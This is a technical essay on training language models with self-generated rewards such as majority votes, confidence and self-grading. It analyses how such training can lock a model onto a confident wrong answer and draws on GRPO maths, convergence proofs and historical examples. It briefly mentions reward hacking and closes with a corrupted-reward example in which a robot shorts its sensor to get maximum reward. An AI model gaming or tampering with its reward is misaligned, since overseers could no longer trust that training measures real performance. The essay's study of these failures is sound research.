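# Reinforcement learning from self-generated feedback: can a model train itself into stable error?

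## How a model can be trained on its own judgement

Reinforcement learning from self-generated feedback is a family of methods that train language models without needing known correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces text, and a program scores it and adjusts the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Normally the score comes from outside the model, such as from a comparison with a known answer. In these methods it comes from the model itself, based on how often its answers agree with each other, how confident its predictions are, or what grade it gives its own work.

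These methods often raise test scores, at least for a while. The risk is that when a model is confidently wrong, training on its confidence reinforces the error. Whether the error can become lasting depends a good deal on how the training step turns scores into changes in the model.

### Policy, reward and update

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model samples one according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This makes the model a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A *reward* is a number assigned to a response.

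Policy-gradient training samples some responses, scores them, and moves the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) a small step. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, write the direction of that step as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $J$ the average reward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes $y$ more probable. The *advantage* $A(y)$ is the reward of $y$ minus the average reward for that prompt. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a positive score makes the response likelier and a negative score makes it less likely. The model receives nothing else from the reward. Two responses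 with the same score get the same weight in the update, even if one earned it by sound reasoning and the other by luck.

The average has to come from somewhere. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of similar size to estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which most of the work on self-generated rewards now uses. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and computes

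$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The DeepSeekMath experiments sampled 64 responses per question. When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training makes the correct steps in a low-scoring response less likely along with the mistake.

GRPO also restrains changes to the policy in two ways. Clipping limits how much one update can change a token's probability. A second term penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself, based on KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This penalty slows the drift, but it can't correct an error that the reference model already had.

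Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. A group of responses scored 0 and 1 produces the same advantages as a group scored 0.50 and 0.51, if the same proportion gets the higher score. If every response in the group gets the same reward, there is no spread, and the prompt contributes no update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, lists unanimous groups as a separate fault and recommends changing the data or the sampling.

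### Gold rewards and their substitutes

The *gold reward* compares a response with the ground truth, which is the correct answer or real outcome, independent of the model's own judgement. In mathematics, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. For code, it is based on the results of running the program against a set of tests. Researchers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

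A *self-generated reward* uses only the model's outputs, confidence or judgements. The simplest kind rewards agreement. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sample many responses to an unlabelled question, extract the final answers $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_N$, and take the most frequent one, $y_{\text{maj}}$, as if it were correct. An answer used in this way is a *pseudo-label*. The *majority-vote reward* is then

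$$R(\hat y_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat y_i=y_{\text{maj}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The main experiments take a majority vote over 64 responses and use 32 of them in the update. The "majority" answer is the most common one, even if it gets less than half the votes. On a hard question with scattered answers, the pseudo-label might be an answer that only a fifth of the responses gave.

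Confidence rewards look at the probabilities behind the text. Intuitor, the method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, put forward, uses *self-certainty*:

$$\text{Self-certainty}(o\mid q)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p_{\pi_\theta}(\cdot\mid q,o_{<i})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o$ the response, $|o|$ its length in tokens, and $U$ the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary equal probability. The score is high when the model's next-token predictions are far from uniform. Zhao and colleagues use this score in place of $r_i$ in the GRPO formula.

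RENT, from Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewards low entropy instead. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the reward is its negative, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the response:

$$R(y)=-\frac{H_1+H_2+\dots+H_T}{T},\qquad H_t=-\sum_{w}p_t(w)\log p_t(w)$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at position $t$, the sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and $p_t(w)$ is the probability of that token at that position.

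With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split of probability gives a self-certainty of 0 and an entropy reward of −0.69. A 90 to 10 split gives 0.51 and −0.33, and a 99 to 1 split gives 1.61 and −0.06. Both rewards rise as the model becomes more confident, but the entropy reward cannot exceed zero, while self-certainty has no upper limit. Neither formula takes into account which token is right. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that such quantities are not probabilities of being correct unless someone calibrates them against outside evidence.

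In the remaining family, self-grading, the model is given a question, one or more candidate answers and judging instructions, and it returns a score or names the better answer. According to the same survey, Self-Rewarding Language Models has one model write several responses and grade them, then trains it to favour the highest-graded response over the lowest. A follow-up, Meta-Rewarding, also has the model judge its own judgements, so that its judging is trained too. Other systems use the grades directly in a policy-gradient update.

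Majority voting needs short answers that a program can compare, and Prabhudesai and colleagues point out that it cannot score a long free-form response. Confidence and self-grading, however, can be used to score almost any response, so they are attractive for the tasks where mistakes are hardest to notice.

### Why developers want such rewards

The most obvious reason to train a model on its own judgement is the expense of gold rewards. Zhao and colleagues note that these rewards require experts to write out solutions in mathematics, and thorough test suites and an environment to run them in for programming. Every new task needs a new answer or test. Rewarding agreement among the model's own responses adds almost no work, because group-based training already samples many responses per prompt.

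Even with unlimited money, developers might also lack correct answers to train on. Shafayat and colleagues argue that superhuman performance will require training on questions whose answers people may not know. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, likewise expect reliable ground truth to become infeasible to obtain as models surpass human experts in specialised fields. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a more everyday case, in which a model is used on a new or specialised subject after deployment and nobody has prepared labels or a reliable checker.

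The substitutes do carry information. Consistent answers are correct more often than inconsistent ones, and Prabhudesai and colleagues found that accuracy and confidence rose together during training. However, researchers tested these methods mostly on mathematics problems with known answers, which they withheld from training and used afterwards for marking. This is sensible experimental practice, but it means that much of the evidence comes from problems where a gold reward was available all along, and much less from the questions without known answers that motivate the work.

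### Eight samples, worked by hand

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 14, and a model produces eight responses, five ending in 12 and three in 14. Under the gold reward, the three correct responses earn 1 and the other five earn 0. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each response ending in 14 therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each ending in 12 has (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77, so the update raises the probability of 14.

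The majority-vote reward gives 1 to each response ending in 12 and 0 to the rest. The mean becomes 0.625, the standard deviation stays the same, and every advantage changes sign.

For confidence and self-grading, the direction depends on which responses have lower entropy or better grades, not on the vote count. The table therefore shows both possibilities, using made-up scores that are the same for all responses with the same answer.

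| Reward | Score of each "12" | Score of each "14" | Advantage of "12" | Advantage of "14" | Answer that gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0 | 1 | −0.77 | +1.29 | 14 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 12 |
| Low entropy, model surer of 12 | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 12 |
| Low entropy, model surer of 14 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.77 | +1.29 | 14 |
| Self-grading, grader prefers 12 | 8 | 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 12 |
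| Self-grading, grader prefers 14 | 5 | 8 | −0.77 | +1.29 | 14 |

The numbers repeat because normalisation always produces the same pair of magnitudes when there are only two distinct scores, split five to three. A slight preference therefore produces as strong an update as a large one. Real confidence scores differ from response to response, and the net update then favours the answer with the higher average score.

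The majority vote will sometimes pick the correct answer, 14, by luck, and the update will then favour it. If the policy really gives 12 a probability of 5/8 and 14 the rest, a fresh group of eight will have a majority for 12 about 65% of the time, a tie 21% of the time and a majority for 14 about 14% of the time. If training raises the probability of 12 to 80%, a majority for 14 occurs in only about 1% of groups, and at 95% it occurs in roughly one group in 65,000. This is the intuition behind calling such a state metastable, which means that it withstands small disturbances for a long time but can give way to a large or rare one.

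At that last point, where the probability of 14 has fallen to 5%, about a third of groups still contain at least one correct response. A lone correct response among eight gets an advantage of +2.65 under the gold reward and −2.65 under the majority vote. When all eight responses end in 12, both rewards give every response the same score and neither produces an update, so even the gold reward can't reinforce a correct answer that the model never samples.

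The example also treats the question in isolation. A real model uses the same parameters to answer every question, so training on one changes its answers to others, sometimes for the better. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports a run in which the majority answer was initially wrong on 66 problems. After 20 steps, it was correct on 13 of them.

### The self-confirming loop

A *self-confirming loop* is a training loop in which an error produces the feedback that strengthens it. In the example, 12 wins the vote, so the model is rewarded for answering 12 and gives that answer more often in the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular false answer earns the reward and gains vote share from round to round.

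Self-reinforcement isn't harmful in itself. Zhao and colleagues describe Intuitor as a self-reinforcing learning loop and consider this a merit, because the same process strengthens correct answers that the model already favours. It becomes harmful when the learner and its judge share a mistake. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) applied the term "self-confirming loop" to self-rewarding training, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, explains the mechanism. When the same weights generate and evaluate answers, the biases of the two roles correlate, and the loop favours the errors the model is most confident in. The survey distinguishes this from the usual kind of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in an explicit judge. In a self-confirming loop, a model can drift into error without exploiting anything, even while answering as well as it can.

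### Collapse and lock-in

Papers on this subject use "collapse" for very different outcomes. Shafayat and colleagues describe a model that, after long training on majority votes, produced nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to every question. The reward permits this because a policy that always gives the same answer agrees with itself perfectly. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, describes a similar end point, in which the model gives one answer to every problem and its self-assessed reward is near the maximum. According to He and colleagues, rewarding raw probability instead tends to produce overly short responses, while entropy rewards often lead to padding with repeated tokens. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) uses "mode collapse" for output that is either nonsense or a single repeated string.

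*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses "incorrect mode collapse" for a policy that concentrates on a popular wrong answer, although the text around that answer may still read well. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 papers on models trained on synthetic data and found eight definitions of the related term "model collapse". In one case, two research groups looked at the same graph, in which an error measure doubled and then levelled off. One group called it collapse, and the other took it as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

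*Collapse* is the loss of variety or accuracy when a policy concentrates on one answer or on degenerate outputs. In its obvious form, anyone who reads a few responses will notice it. *Lock-in* is convergence on a plausible wrong answer that the training signal no longer corrects. (*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* uses "frame lock-in" differently, for a loop that keeps pursuing an objective no longer worth pursuing.) Lock-in can affect a single question while the model still answers others well. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that once the vote on a question has settled on a wrong answer, the model seldom returns to the correct one.

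A program can flag repetition, missing answers or a sudden change in length without knowing any solutions. These checks miss a wrong answer that the model has locked in, because its responses are fluent and consistent, its confidence is high, and the rewards no longer vary. The same is true of a question that the model has correctly mastered. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* classes the self-confirming loop as a failure that can be detected from inside, because a reward tied to confidence leaves a trace in quantities that the loop already tracks. But that trace only shows that reward follows confidence, which also happens when the model is right. Telling the two cases apart takes some evidence about the answer that did not come from the same model.

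In an intermediate case, a model gives the same well-formed answer to every question. Any single response can look fine, but comparing answers to unrelated questions immediately reveals the problem without an answer key.

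## Proofs about which answer wins, and how long it stays

Chance can decide a single vote, but its effects largely average out over many updates on the same question, and an equation can describe the average change. In such equations, whichever answer leads at the start usually takes over, whether or not it is correct. A training term that keeps the answers varied can weaken or prevent this. How long a wrong answer lasts once it has taken over depends partly on the randomness that the equations leave out.

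### Two answers and a balance point

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) mainly proposes rewarding each model by another model's votes, but it also analyses majority-vote training on one question, treating all the wrong answers as one. The policy is then described by the probability $p$ of the correct answer. The derivation uses the log-odds, $\ell=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero when the two answers are equally likely, positive when the correct one is more likely and negative when it is less likely.

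Suppose the model samples $K$ responses and $C$ of them are correct. The standard deviation of the majority-vote rewards is then $\sqrt{C(K-C)}/K$. A correct response changes the log-odds by its advantage times $1-p$, and a wrong one by its advantage times $-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability of answering correctly. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the terms containing $p$ cancel. The average change in the log-odds therefore has magnitude exactly $\sqrt{C(K-C)}/K$, and is positive if the correct answer won the vote and negative if it lost. With three correct responses out of eight, the change is −0.48.

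Averaging over all the groups that the policy might produce, and converting from log-odds back to probability, gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\;p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}\!\left(C-\frac K2\right)\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. The factor $p(1-p)$, which comes from the conversion, is largest at $p=1/2$ and close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1, so a confident policy changes slowly. The sign is +1 if the correct answer wins the vote and −1 if it loses. The last factor is the strength of the push, which is 0.5 for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $C$, which follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $K$ tosses of a biased coin.

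To find whether $p$ rises or falls on average, Yang and colleagues pair each possible vote with its mirror image. A 4–3 vote for the correct answer and a 4–3 vote against it change $p$ by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the pair's average effect depends on which vote is more likely. If $p=0.4$, the vote for the correct answer is two-thirds as likely as the vote against it. For 5–2 votes the ratio is 0.30, and for 6–1 votes it is 0.13. The vote for the wrong answer is more likely in every pair, so $p$ falls on average. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that $p$ rises on average whenever it is above 1/2.

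For groups of three, the equation simplifies to

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\sqrt2\,\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2(2p-1)$$

This is zero at 0, 1/2 and 1. The point 1/2 is unstable, because any small departure from it grows, while 0 and 1 are *attractors*, meaning that training moves nearby policies toward them. Larger groups change the speed but not these three points. They also make the vote more likely to pick the answer the policy already produces more often, so extra computation on the vote hurts a correct answer that is slightly behind. At $p=0.45$, a vote among three samples picks the correct answer about 43% of the time, and a vote among 65 does so only about 21% of the time.

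The threshold of 1/2 depends on treating all wrong answers as one. If the correct answer has probability $p = 0.3$ and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, the correct one usually wins the vote even though $p$ is below 1/2. The equation also leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and it describes the limit of very small steps.

### How quickly the leader takes over

He and colleagues keep the KL penalty and ask how far a single step can move the policy. Let $p$ now be the probability of the majority answer, whether right or wrong, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty. For a fixed majority answer, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, giving

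$$p^{*}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

One training step moves the policy part of the way from $p$ to $p^*$, so $p^*$ is a ceiling. At $\beta=1$, the odds can grow by a factor of at most 2.72 per step, so a majority answer with a probability of 0.60 can reach at most 0.80 after one step, 0.92 after two and 0.97 after three. With a weaker penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, and the ceiling after one step is above 0.9999.

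They prove that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 *geometrically*, meaning the remaining gap eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. The stated factor is $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 at $\beta=1$. According to He and colleagues' full proof, this factor applies in the ideal case where every step reaches its ceiling. If each step covers only a tenth of the distance to that ceiling, the gap eventually shrinks by about 6% per step.

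In the theorem's limit, every response ends in the initial majority answer, but the chains of reasoning that lead to it keep their original relative probabilities. The model can therefore still write varied, readable solutions. This outcome is much closer to lock-in than to a collapse into repeated tokens.

The proof also updates the reference model to match the policy at each step, so the penalty applies only to the change made in the next step. If the reference stayed at the starting model, where the majority answer had a probability of 0.60, the best policy at $\beta=1$ would give that answer a probability of 0.80 however long training went on. A strong penalty for moving away from a fixed reference can thus stop the policy from becoming certain, although the wrong answer remains the most likely one.

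Most importantly, He and colleagues assume that the majority answer never changes. Their theorem describes how a policy concentrates on its first majority answer if that answer keeps winning, so it cannot rule out that a wrong majority loses its lead. The justification for the assumption is that the most frequent answer in a very large sample is almost surely the most probable one, and training then makes it more probable. Small samples are less dependable. In the earlier example with eight responses, the less probable answer sometimes won by chance.

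He and colleagues checked the assumption by training on four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 responses per step. The leading answers began with 7% to 15% of the responses, kept the lead throughout, and had between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. This supports the assumption for very large samples, where chance has little influence, but it is weaker evidence for the groups of 8 to 64 that are more common in practice. In separate runs on 25 single problems with an entropy reward, the model's most likely answer switched between correct and incorrect in three.

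A further assumption concerns speed. The theorem as stated requires only that the majority's probability rises at every step, but a quantity can rise forever and still level off below 1. The proof needs each step to cover at least some fixed fraction of the available distance. Yang and colleagues' equation does not have this property. When $p$ is small, it reduces to approximately

$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx-\eta\sqrt{K-1}\;p^2$$

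so the probability of a losing correct answer eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$, which is much slower than geometric decay. With groups of 16 and $\eta=0.1$, a correct answer that starts at 10% would still have about 2% after 100 updates and about a quarter of a percent after 1,000. The four test problems behaved more as the theorem predicts: on one of them, the share of all other answers fell from 20% to 7% to 2.3% to 1% at ten-step intervals. The equation may therefore overstate how long a losing answer lingers in practice.

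### Three regimes of exploration

Both analyses leave out *exploration*, any term in the reward or the training objective that keeps the policy spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, add it and work out which final states are stable. Their clearest results use an agreement reward, which pays each answer the probability that another sample gives the same one. With $n$ possible answers, they describe training as

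$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=p_i\Big(p_i-\sum_j p_j^2\Big)+c\Big(\frac1n-p_i\Big)$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of answer $i$, the raw score that the model converts into its probability $p_i$. The first term strengthens answers that are more probable than the average sampled answer. The second pulls every probability toward $1/n$, and the exploration coefficient $c$ sets the strength of the pull.

If ten answers are equally likely except that one has a tiny lead, the reward makes that lead grow at a rate of 0.10 times its size, while exploration shrinks it at a rate of $c$ times its size. When $c$ is below 0.10, even the smallest lead grows, and the answer that was most probable at the start wins. The only stable policies are then *committed* ones, in which a single answer dominates. At $c=0.05$, for example, the leader settles at about 95%, and the other nine answers at about half a percent each.

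For a policy with one leader of probability $M$ and nine equal rivals, reward and exploration balance when

$$c=\frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M)$$

The right-hand side is largest at $M=1/2$, where it equals $n/(4(n-1))$, or about 0.28. Above that value, no committed policy can last, and training moves every policy to the uniform one.

When $c$ is between 0.10 and 0.28, the outcome depends on where the leader starts. At $c=0.20$, a leader that starts above about 24% climbs to 76%, while one that starts below 24% falls back to 10%. A developer who waits until collapse is visible therefore needs more exploration than would have prevented it. A coefficient of 0.18 is enough to stop a leader that starts at 20%, but one that starts at 40% requires 0.27, and releasing a committed policy always requires 0.28.

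In this model, avoiding collapse this way also erases what the policy had learned. It lowers the probability of the answer the policy favors, whether that answer is right or wrong. A uniform policy over ten answers gives the correct one a probability of 10%, no better than guessing.

The boundaries also depend on the reward. For the majority-vote reward with ten answers and groups of 16, Hwang and Hwang calculated boundaries of 0.36 and 0.77, compared with 0.09 and 0.24 for the agreement reward estimated from groups of the same size. They calculated the majority-vote values only for policies with one leading answer and the rest equally likely. Majority voting turns a modest lead into a much larger difference in reward, so it takes more exploration to counteract that difference.

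GRPO divides the reward, but not a separate penalty, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the same calculations, this doubled the exploration needed to release a committed policy under the majority-vote reward and multiplied it by 6.6 under the agreement reward. A coefficient tuned for one reward can therefore fail with another. Hwang and Hwang estimate that TTRL's standard KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) is far too weak to prevent commitment, although the comparison is rough. In their model, raising the sampling temperature, which makes the policy's choices more random, changes only how fast the policy commits.

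### Why exploration cannot correct a wrong majority

The exploration terms above treat all answers alike, so relabelling the answers would leave the equations unchanged. Hwang and Hwang prove that under this condition no answer can overtake another. To overtake, an answer would first have to draw level, but two answers with equal probabilities receive identical updates, so they would stay level. Running the equation backwards shows that they must also have been level from the start, which contradicts one of them having started ahead.

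Exploration of this kind can keep a correct minority answer in the samples, where a separate checker might find it, but the wrong answer remains more common. Reversing the order requires a signal that depends on more than how common each answer currently is, such as a verifier that rejects some consistent but wrong answers. The proof covers only the average change on one question, so random sampling and the influence of other questions can still change the order.

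Hwang and Hwang tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. They chose 128 competition problems from the MATH-500 set so that the model's most frequent answer was initially wrong on half of them. They replaced the pull toward uniformity with a bonus for rare answers. If $N$ of the $G$ responses in a group give the same answer, that answer earns a bonus of $-c_b\log(N/G)$, where $c_b$ sets the bonus's strength.

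The required strength follows from a group in which all responses but one agree. The majority responses earn a reward of 1, while the lone dissenter earns 0 but has a bonus larger by $c_b\log(G-1)$. The dissenter comes out ahead if

$$c_b>\frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

which is 0.51 for groups of eight. GRPO then divides the total by its standard deviation, which leaves the order unchanged. If the program adds the bonus after the division, however, it competes with a reward gap that the division has enlarged to 3.02. The required strength rises to 1.55 for a policy close to collapse and about 1.38 for one that is still spread out.

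With no bonus, the model had collapsed onto a single answer for 66% to 79% of the problems Hwang and Hwang counted after 200 steps. A bonus of 0.6 added before the division reduced this to between 0% and 2%. The same bonus added after the division had almost no effect, leaving the figure at 62% to 77%. These results held across five or six runs, so the predicted difference between the two placements is well supported, at least for this model and set of problems.

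The benefit depended on how Hwang and Hwang measured accuracy:

| Measure of accuracy | Before training | Majority vote, no bonus | Majority vote with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled response | 0.354 | 0.481 | 0.365 |
| At least one of 32 responses correct | not given | 0.561 | 0.710 |
| Best of 32, chosen by a separate scoring model | 0.603 | 0.526 | 0.569 |

The bonus kept many more correct answers available but lost almost all of the improvement in single-response accuracy. The figure of 0.481 without the bonus is close to what the choice of problems would predict, because a policy that fully committed to its initial favourites would be right on about half of them. The last row shows that when a separate model picked the best response, the untrained model did better than either trained version. On these problems, training the model on its own votes made its samples less useful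 to a later checker, and exploration only partly made up for that.

### Stable or metastable?

In the equations without exploration, a policy that has committed to a wrong answer is stable, because any small improvement shrinks again. In real training, sampling adds random variation, so this state may be only metastable, meaning that a large disturbance, or an unlikely run of small ones, can eventually dislodge the policy. A policy whose majority answer is wrong would most naturally escape through a run of votes that the correct answer wins by chance.

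The table shows how likely the correct answer is to win a single vote by luck when a model samples 16 responses and there are only two possible answers. The correct answer needs at least nine of the 16 responses to win.

| Probability of the correct answer | Chance of at least nine votes | Groups per lucky vote, on average | Chance that all 16 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 14% | 7 | 0.03% |
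| 0.30 | 2.6% | 39 | 0.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.15% | 680 | 2.8% |
| 0.10 | 0.0006% | 170,000 | 19% |
| 0.05 | 0.0000016% | 62 million | 44% |

When the correct answer has a probability of 0.3, it wins about 2.6% of votes outright and ties in another 4.9%, which either answer can win. At 0.1, it wins outright about six times in a million. For comparison, each problem in Hwang and Hwang's runs came up about 25 times. Larger groups make escape harder. Doubling the group from 16 to 32 cuts the chance of an outright win at a probability of 0.3 to about 0.5%.

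One lucky vote is rarely enough to move a model out of a wrong majority. In Yang and colleagues' model, raising the correct answer's probability from 0.3 to the balance point at 0.5 means raising its log-odds by 0.85. With $\eta=0.1$, a 9–7 win raises them by only 0.05, and a typical 11–5 loss reverses nearly all of that. Escape would require at least 18 more wins than losses, while losses are far more common. With a learning rate ten times as large, two wins in a row could be enough, but an unlucky vote could also overturn a correct majority more easily.

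The last column of the table shows a second obstacle, which is that unanimous groups contribute no update and become more common as the policy concentrates on one answer. At a correct-answer probability of 1%, 85% of groups are unanimous. This weakens both the pressure toward the wrong answer and the random movement that might have led away from it. Most of the remaining updates come from groups with one or two correct responses, and these updates lower the correct answer's probability further.

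In this model, the correct answer is not guaranteed to win a vote eventually, however long training continues. The chance that it wins a vote is roughly proportional to the ninth power of $p$, and $p$ itself keeps falling. If $p$ starts at 0.1 and follows the average equation with $\eta=0.1$, the expected number of correct majorities over an unlimited number of future groups is about 0.00003. A wrong majority is therefore metastable while the correct answer is close behind, but once the correct answer is rare, the wrong one is effectively permanent unless something other than its own votes disturbs it.

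Hwang and Hwang observed policies leaving supposedly stable states in a small neural network that chose among 256 ordered actions. With exploration slightly below the strength that should release every collapsed policy, 22% and 28% of the collapsed policies escaped in two runs. They escaped between 100 and 5,600 steps into training, roughly as expected of metastable states. But exploration had already brought those policies close to the edge of stability, and they escaped to a spread-out state rather than to a correct answer. The experiment shows that random escape is possible, but not that a model would recover from an entrenched mistake.

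### What a one-question model leaves out

Questions share the model's parameters, so updates from other questions can shift the answer to a question even when that question's own groups are unanimous. This weakens the conclusion that a wrong answer becomes permanent. Such shifts don't depend on the correct answer winning a vote, so the probabilities in the table don't limit them.

Hwang and Hwang saw the effect when they trained a general-purpose model on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The model came to give the same letter for most of the questions, and on some it switched to another letter after it had already settled on one. Under the one-question equations, it would have settled on its initial favourite for each question and stayed there. Neither change depended on which option was correct, so shared parameters can spread a wrong answer as well as dislodge one.

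The equations also treat an answer as a single choice from a fixed list, whereas a model reaches it through a long chain of tokens and sometimes gives no answer. The official TTRL code gives unanswered responses a reward of zero and includes them in the group. If a group has one unanswered response and all the others agree, training therefore reinforces the majority answer for scoring higher than the unanswered one. Hwang and Hwang calculate that if the share of unanswered responses stays fixed above zero, a fully collapsed policy remains stable under ordinary policy-gradient training, however large the bonus for rare answers is. In practice that share tends to fall, because training also discourages unanswered responses.

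## The assumption that a true reward is available

Researchers developed reinforcement learning on problems such as games, where the rules determine who wins. The same algorithms run unmodified on self-generated rewards, because they use only the reward's value, not its source. A policy that earns more true reward is better by definition, but if the reward is self-generated, the improvement has to be shown separately. Results from machine learning and economics suggest that a learner often can't do this from its own experience.

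### A value function with no anchor

Textbooks define a reinforcement learning problem as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. The reward function is given as part of the problem, so an algorithm has no step that checks whether the reward is correct.

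Many algorithms learn a *value function* $v(s)$, an estimate of the total future reward from state $s$. It should satisfy

$$v(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[R+\gamma\,v(S')\mid s\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward for the next step, $S'$ is the state that follows, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In words, a state is worth what the next step pays plus the value of where it leads. The algorithm compares the two sides as it plays and adjusts $v$ to shrink the difference.

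In a small example game with no discounting ($\gamma=1$), a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. The opening leads to position A or position B with equal probability. The player wins three times in four from A and one time in four from B. The equation gives A a value of 0.75, B 0.25 and the opening 0.5.

Without fixed values for winning and losing, only $v(s)=\mathbb{E}[v(S')\mid s]$ remains. If every position, including the final ones, has a value of 7, both sides of the equation equal 7. Any other constant also works. The error is then zero, so the algorithm changes nothing, although its values are useless for choosing a move. The equation also holds if a win has a value of 0 and a loss 1, but then A is worth 0.25 and B is worth 0.75, which ranks the two positions backwards.

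Discounting doesn't solve the problem. In a game that never ends, with $\gamma=0.9$ and no rewards, the only bounded solution gives every position a value of zero, which is also useless. The equation fixes how the values of different positions relate to each other, but only the reward connects them to winning. Shafayat and colleagues described a close parallel, a collapsed model that gave the same answer to every question.

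### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes an early learning program that had this difficulty. The program scored a board using a weighted sum of 16 features, plus a term for the difference in pieces. To choose a move, it looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked backwards, assuming each side would pick its best option. It then adjusted the weights to bring this result and its earlier, direct score closer together.

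Samuel recognised the circularity, writing that "the only measuring parameter available is this same scoring polynomial" that the program was trying to improve. Looking ahead was part of the solution. The further ahead the program looks, the less the quality of its scoring matters, because more of the result comes from playing out moves under the rules. A crude score applied several moves later can therefore correct a direct score of the current board.

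Samuel's other safeguard was to exclude the piece-advantage term from learning. He explained that if the term's sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at that. The experimenter therefore had to fix the sign as part of defining the program's task.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, later argued that these safeguards were incomplete. The learning rule had no reward for winning and did not treat final positions differently from others. As Samuel had acknowledged, the program could have made its scores consistent by giving every position the same value. A large fixed weight on piece advantage made this less likely, but the adjustable weights could still have cancelled out its effect.

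Game results did affect the program through self-play. A version called Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while its opponent, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game. If Alpha won or was ahead when play stopped, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost or was behind, it got a black mark, and after three marks the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero. Samuel believed this drastic change helped the program escape local peaks, settings that were better than their neighbours but not the best available. Sutton and Barto suggest that it may instead have moved the program away from scoring rules that were consistent but had little to do with winning.

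They also describe TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which used a similar learning rule but had a reward for winning. It started with random weights and almost no knowledge of backgammon strategy. After about 300,000 games against itself, it played roughly as well as the best earlier programs. The comparison with checkers isn't controlled, since the games, computers and networks all differed. But TD-Gammon does show that a program can learn a lot from its own play when the rules, not its own scores, decide who won.

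### Corrupted reward channels

Standard methods can handle a noisy reward if the errors average out. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies rewards with errors that do not average out. It adds a *corruption function* to the decision process. This function converts the true reward of each state into the reward the agent observes. In one of its examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

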